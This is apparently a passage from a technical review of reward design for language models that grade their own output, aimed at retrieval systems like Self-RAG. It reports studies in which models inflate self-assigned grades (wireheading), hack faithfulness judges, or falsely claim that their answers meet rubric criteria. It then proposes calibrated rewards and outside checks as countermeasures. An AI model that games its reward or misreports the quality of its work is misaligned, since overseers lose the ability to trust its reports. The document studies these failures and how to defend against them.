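The closest experiment is in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025). Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task. The models in the experiment write a numerical grade after each answer, not reflection tokens, but the design isolates the effect of rewarding a model according to its own grade.

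They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used 100 examples. There were three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of the answer |
| Honest | Yes | The outside measure, ignoring the model's grade |
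| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's grade |

On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the Selfgrade condition, where the model's own grade set the reward, but its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 in the Control condition, where training ignored the grade. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Control.

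The 0.55 shows that a model can overrate itself without being rewarded for it. Part of it may also come from the outside measure, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and so can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words. Since both conditions used the same prompt and measure, the extra 0.37 is better evidence of the reward's effect.

Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and still overrate its work. Support judgements probably fall between arithmetic and summarisation, because a date either matches a passage or doesn't, while the line between partial and full support is less clear.

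Africa and Ting also prove that, if the top grade is always available and honest work always earns less, claiming the top grade earns the most. The proof doesn't show that training will find this strategy, which is why the experiment matters. But the experiment used only small models, and the Selfgrade reward contained no outside information about the task. A developer who combined a self-assigned support grade with a reward for correct answers might see less grade inflation.

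### Shared context can inflate grades too

Grades can become inflated without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had the same model judge and revise college application essays. The model scored each draft from 1 to 10, gave feedback, and then revised the essay. They repeated this five times for each of 23 human-written essays under four conditions, and three people graded each version using the same criteria.

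With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. But when the same model judged each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the human ones. So using the same model for both roles wasn't enough to cause the gap.

The gap between the judge's scores and human scores seemed to depend on shared context. It appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and was statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. It was also smaller with GPT-4. People and the GPT-3.5 judge agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or fell. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge made the same misjudgements about these less clear-cut qualities.

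Self-RAG grades a sentence in the same context where it wrote it, which includes its earlier decision that the passage was relevant. An operator could ask for the support grade again in a fresh input containing only the request, passage and sentence. It's uncertain whether this would help, because Self-RAG doesn't revise its text in response to its grades, and checking support is a narrower task than judging an essay.

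### Do models favour their own text?

A model might also be a poor judge of its own text because it prefers that text to other models' writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B on summaries of news articles from two datasets. When choosing between two summaries, all three models favoured their own.

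GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 73.5 percent of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries more than 90 percent of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues ruled out some other explanations but acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

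Two details make the result less worrying for Self-RAG, which is also based on Llama 2. When Llama 2 rated one summary at a time, as Self-RAG rates its drafts, it gave similar scores to all the sources. And Self-RAG wrote every draft it compares, so an equal bonus for its own text wouldn't change their order. The bonus would matter if an operator applied a fixed threshold to the grades or compared them with another system's.

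More recent work tries to separate self-preference from real differences in quality, since a judge that gives its own answers higher scores may simply write better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) focuses on wrong answers. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer in 60 percent of hard cases, but also prefers a similar model's wrong answer in 55 percent. Only the 5-point difference suggests self-preference, and the rest reflects difficulty with the questions.

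These controls can change the conclusion. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that, before any adjustment, Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher than others, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappears once the comparison is controlled.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for medical answers. It found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8 percent, so hiding the names is unlikely to prevent it. Judges also favoured other models from their own family about as much as they favoured themselves.

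The evidence for self-preference is mixed, and more of it concerns overall quality than support. In Selvam and Ghosh's test of factual checking, judges caught planted errors in their own model's answers almost as often as other judges did. A developer should still choose an outside judge from a different model family, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites several findings that judges prefer models related or similar to themselves.

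### Reward accurate grades, not favourable ones

The main remedy is to pay the generator for grades that match an outside verdict. Let q be the generator's stated probability that a claim is supported, and let S be 1 if the outside judge finds it supported and 0 otherwise. The squared error, also called the Brier score, is

*(q − S)²*

Suppose 70 percent of claims are supported. A generator that always gives 1.0 is exactly right on those claims and has an error of 1 on the rest, so its average cost is 0.30. If it always gives 0.7, the average cost is

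*0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21*

The generator therefore no longer gains by approving every claim. It can reduce its penalty further by distinguishing between claims. Suppose it gives 0.85 to each of 80 claims, 68 of them supported, and 0.10 to each of another 20, 2 of them supported. Its average penalty falls to 0.12, although the overall share of supported claims is still 70 percent.

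If S is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, the absolute error, |q − S|, averages 0.30 when the generator always gives 1.0 and 0.42 when it always gives 0.7. The generator would therefore do better by overstating its confidence, because absolute error rewards choosing whichever verdict is more likely. Squared error rewards calibrated probabilities instead.

#### Combining accuracy with a reward for the answer

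Rewarding accurate grades alone doesn't give the generator a reason to write good text. It could write obvious falsehoods, grade them 0 and pay no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine two rewards:

*reward = C − (q − C)²*

C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and q is the model's stated confidence. If an answer is correct with probability p and the model states q = p, the average reward is p². An answer with a 90 percent chance of being right therefore earns an average of 0.81, one with a 50 percent chance earns 0.25, and a deliberate mistake earns nothing. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

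Damani and colleagues prove that this works with squared error and other suitable penalties that have an upper limit. It can fail with the logarithmic penalty used in ordinary language-model training, which has no such limit. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which would earn 0.

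They tested the reward with Qwen2.5 7B on questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, from which they had removed none, one or both of the two that contained the necessary facts. The model was therefore often short of evidence, as a retrieval system can be. The last column averages the results on six other datasets:

| Method | Accuracy on HotpotQA | AUC | Calibration error | Calibration error elsewhere |
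|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same model with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

AUC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The combined reward greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Calibration improved less on other datasets, where an error of 0.21 is still too high for an operator to rely on a stated confidence of 90 percent.

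This experiment shows that a model can write answers and grade them well using the same parameters, provided the verdict it must match comes from outside the model. But C measures whether the answer is correct, not whether a paragraph supports it. If both useful paragraphs are missing but the model remembers the answer, high confidence still earns the full reward.

To train a support token, a developer could replace C with S, the outside judge's support verdict. The judge's mistakes would then affect the reward, which would also favour easy claims. If the generator copies sentences that are 99 percent likely to be supported, its average reward is about 0.98, compared with 0.49 for more informative sentences that are 70 percent likely to be supported. The developer would need another reward for answering the question, which would also have to come from outside the generator.

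#### Confidence rewards in RAG

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar reward to RAG in *CalibraRL*. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer from five Wikipedia passages or to decline. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus a penalty of 0.5 × (c − C)², where c is the average probability of the tokens in the answer, not a number the model writes. The method treats c as fixed when it updates the model, so the model has no direct incentive to change its confidence.

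The reward for declining to answer depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. It is about 0.44 if one attempt is right and five are wrong, and about −0.44 if five are right and one is wrong.

Across both models and three datasets, average calibration error fell by 30.8 percent, but it remained high on HotpotQA, at 0.35 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. This comparison covers the whole method, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to the penalty for inaccurate confidence. Removing that penalty lowered average precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct, by only 1.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen.

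The results also illustrate the problem with easy claims. On Natural Questions with Llama, CalibraRL's precision was 68.7 percent, compared with 63.5 percent for TruthRL, which uses fixed rewards for right answers, wrong answers and declining to answer. But the published scores imply that CalibraRL attempted only about 39 percent of the questions, while TruthRL attempted about 53 percent. CalibraRL therefore answered about 26 percent of all the questions correctly, and TruthRL about 34 percent. Giving fewer correct answers in exchange for higher precision may be worthwhile where mistakes are serious, but precision alone doesn't show that drop.

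Zhang and colleagues, like Damani and colleagues, compare answers with reference answers, so their confidence scores don't measure support. They leave long answers and unreliable verdicts to future work, but a support reward would have to deal with both.

### Rewarding the use of evidence

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) reward something closer to support. They train a search agent and check whether its reasoning after each search uses the search results and stays consistent with them, which they call information–think faithfulness. Their method, VERITAS, adds a reward for this to Search-R1's reward for correct answers.

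The judge is a separate model, so the agent can't raise its reward by changing the grader. Zhou and colleagues trained the judge, Qwen2.5 14B, on 24,000 labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is another case of a critic learning from a stronger teacher. One of them labelled 100 test cases, and the judge agreed with 91 of those labels.

The faithfulness reward had a weight of only 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct answer. These are the averages across seven question-answering datasets:

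| Training | Correct answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No faithfulness reward | 43.1% | 0.608 |
| Faithfulness reward from the start | 43.3% | 0.766 |
| Faithfulness reward introduced gradually after the first pass through the data | 44.7% | 0.697 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agent hacked the faithfulness reward when they applied it from the start, but the evidence is limited. Accuracy was lower than when they introduced the reward gradually, but no lower than without it, and the extra faithfulness could be real. Checking this would require reading the agent's reasoning.

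The reported gains may also be too high. Zhou and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate existing search agents, but they appear to have measured the trained agents' faithfulness with the same judge that supplied the reward. An agent that learned to exploit that judge's errors would look more faithful than it was.

Having a separate judge doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained models with rewards from a judge model that checked their answers against a rubric. As training went on, one model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation, and the judge could still give them high scores. A RAG system might similarly learn to add "as the passage confirms" to claims that the passage doesn't confirm.

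### Honest self-grading in mathematics

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that when their generator wrote a mathematical proof and then assessed it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They designed a reward to fix this generous self-grading.

They first trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatal flaws. They then rewarded the generator for writing a good proof and for agreeing with the verifier about its quality:

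*reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-grade − proof score|) × quality of the self-assessment*

The last factor comes from checking whether the flaws described in the self-assessment exist and justify its grade. Without this check, a model could earn full marks for the right grade while inventing the flaws. If the quality of the self-assessment is 1, the rewards are as follows:

| Verifier's score | Generator's grade | Reward |
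|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and a still higher one for writing a better proof. Because the formula uses absolute error, it trains the generator to choose the most likely grade rather than to give calibrated probabilities. If the generator estimates a 70 percent chance that a proof is perfect and a 30 percent chance that it has a fatal flaw, it maximizes its expected reward by grading the proof as perfect. The formula is therefore a poor model for training a support probability that an operator wants to compare with a threshold.

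After training, the generator was much better at judging its own work. On difficult competition problems, the proof it rated highest out of 32 attempts scored significantly better than the average attempt. Those scores came from the verifier, but mathematicians also graded the model's best proofs from a more intensive search. The model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and when it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. These results don't show how much the self-grading reward contributed, because the system also used a great deal of computation to check and revise proofs.

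Shao and colleagues kept improving the verifier as the generator's proofs became harder to check. In the last two rounds, they replaced human labelling with repeated automatic checks, and the resulting labels agreed well with experts' judgements. A support judge would need similar updates as the generator learned to make new kinds of mistakes. However, a RAG system can often earn a high score by writing something safer and less informative, which is harder to do with a proof because it has to solve the stated problem.

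### Checking the grader from outside

A developer who rewards support grades needs to know which of the four changes the generator has made, and the procedure in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) is suitable for this. Every 20 training steps, the model answers a separate set of unfamiliar tasks, and two judges grade the answers, the one used in training and a stronger one from another model family. The procedure tracks both the gap between their scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects, called the overclaim fraction.

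For Self-RAG, the training judge would be the generator's support token. Suppose the generator marks 140 of 200 test sentences "fully supported" and the outside judge rejects 14 of those, giving an overclaim fraction of 7 percent of all test sentences. If the generator marks 190 after more training and the outside judge rejects 57, the fraction rises to 28.5 percent. The generator's approval rate has risen by 25 percentage points, but the outside judge accepts only 133 of the approved sentences, up from 126.

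The gap alone doesn't show whether the generator's writing or its grading has changed. The developer can find out by also keeping a fixed set of sentences and passages and having each new version of the generator grade them:

| What the generator has learned | Its grades for new answers | Outside support grades for new answers | Outside usefulness grades for new answers | Its grades for the fixed sentences |
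|---|---|---|---|---|
| To write better-supported text | Rise | Rise | Hold or rise | Hold |
| To copy or be vague | Rise | Rise | Fall | Hold |
| To rely on superficial matches | Rise | Hold or fall | Hold or fall | Hold |
| To approve more | Rise | Hold | Hold | Rise |

The fixed set should include many unsupported sentences, because only those can be falsely approved. With 400 of them, a rise in false approvals from 10 to 20 percent would mean 40 more mistakes, which is unlikely to be chance. With 50, it would mean only 5 more.

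*Rubric Dropout* notes that its stronger judge can also be wrong. If the developer repeatedly uses that judge to decide which version of the generator to keep, the chosen version will tend to benefit from the judge's errors. People should therefore grade a final sample that was not used for training or for choosing between versions.
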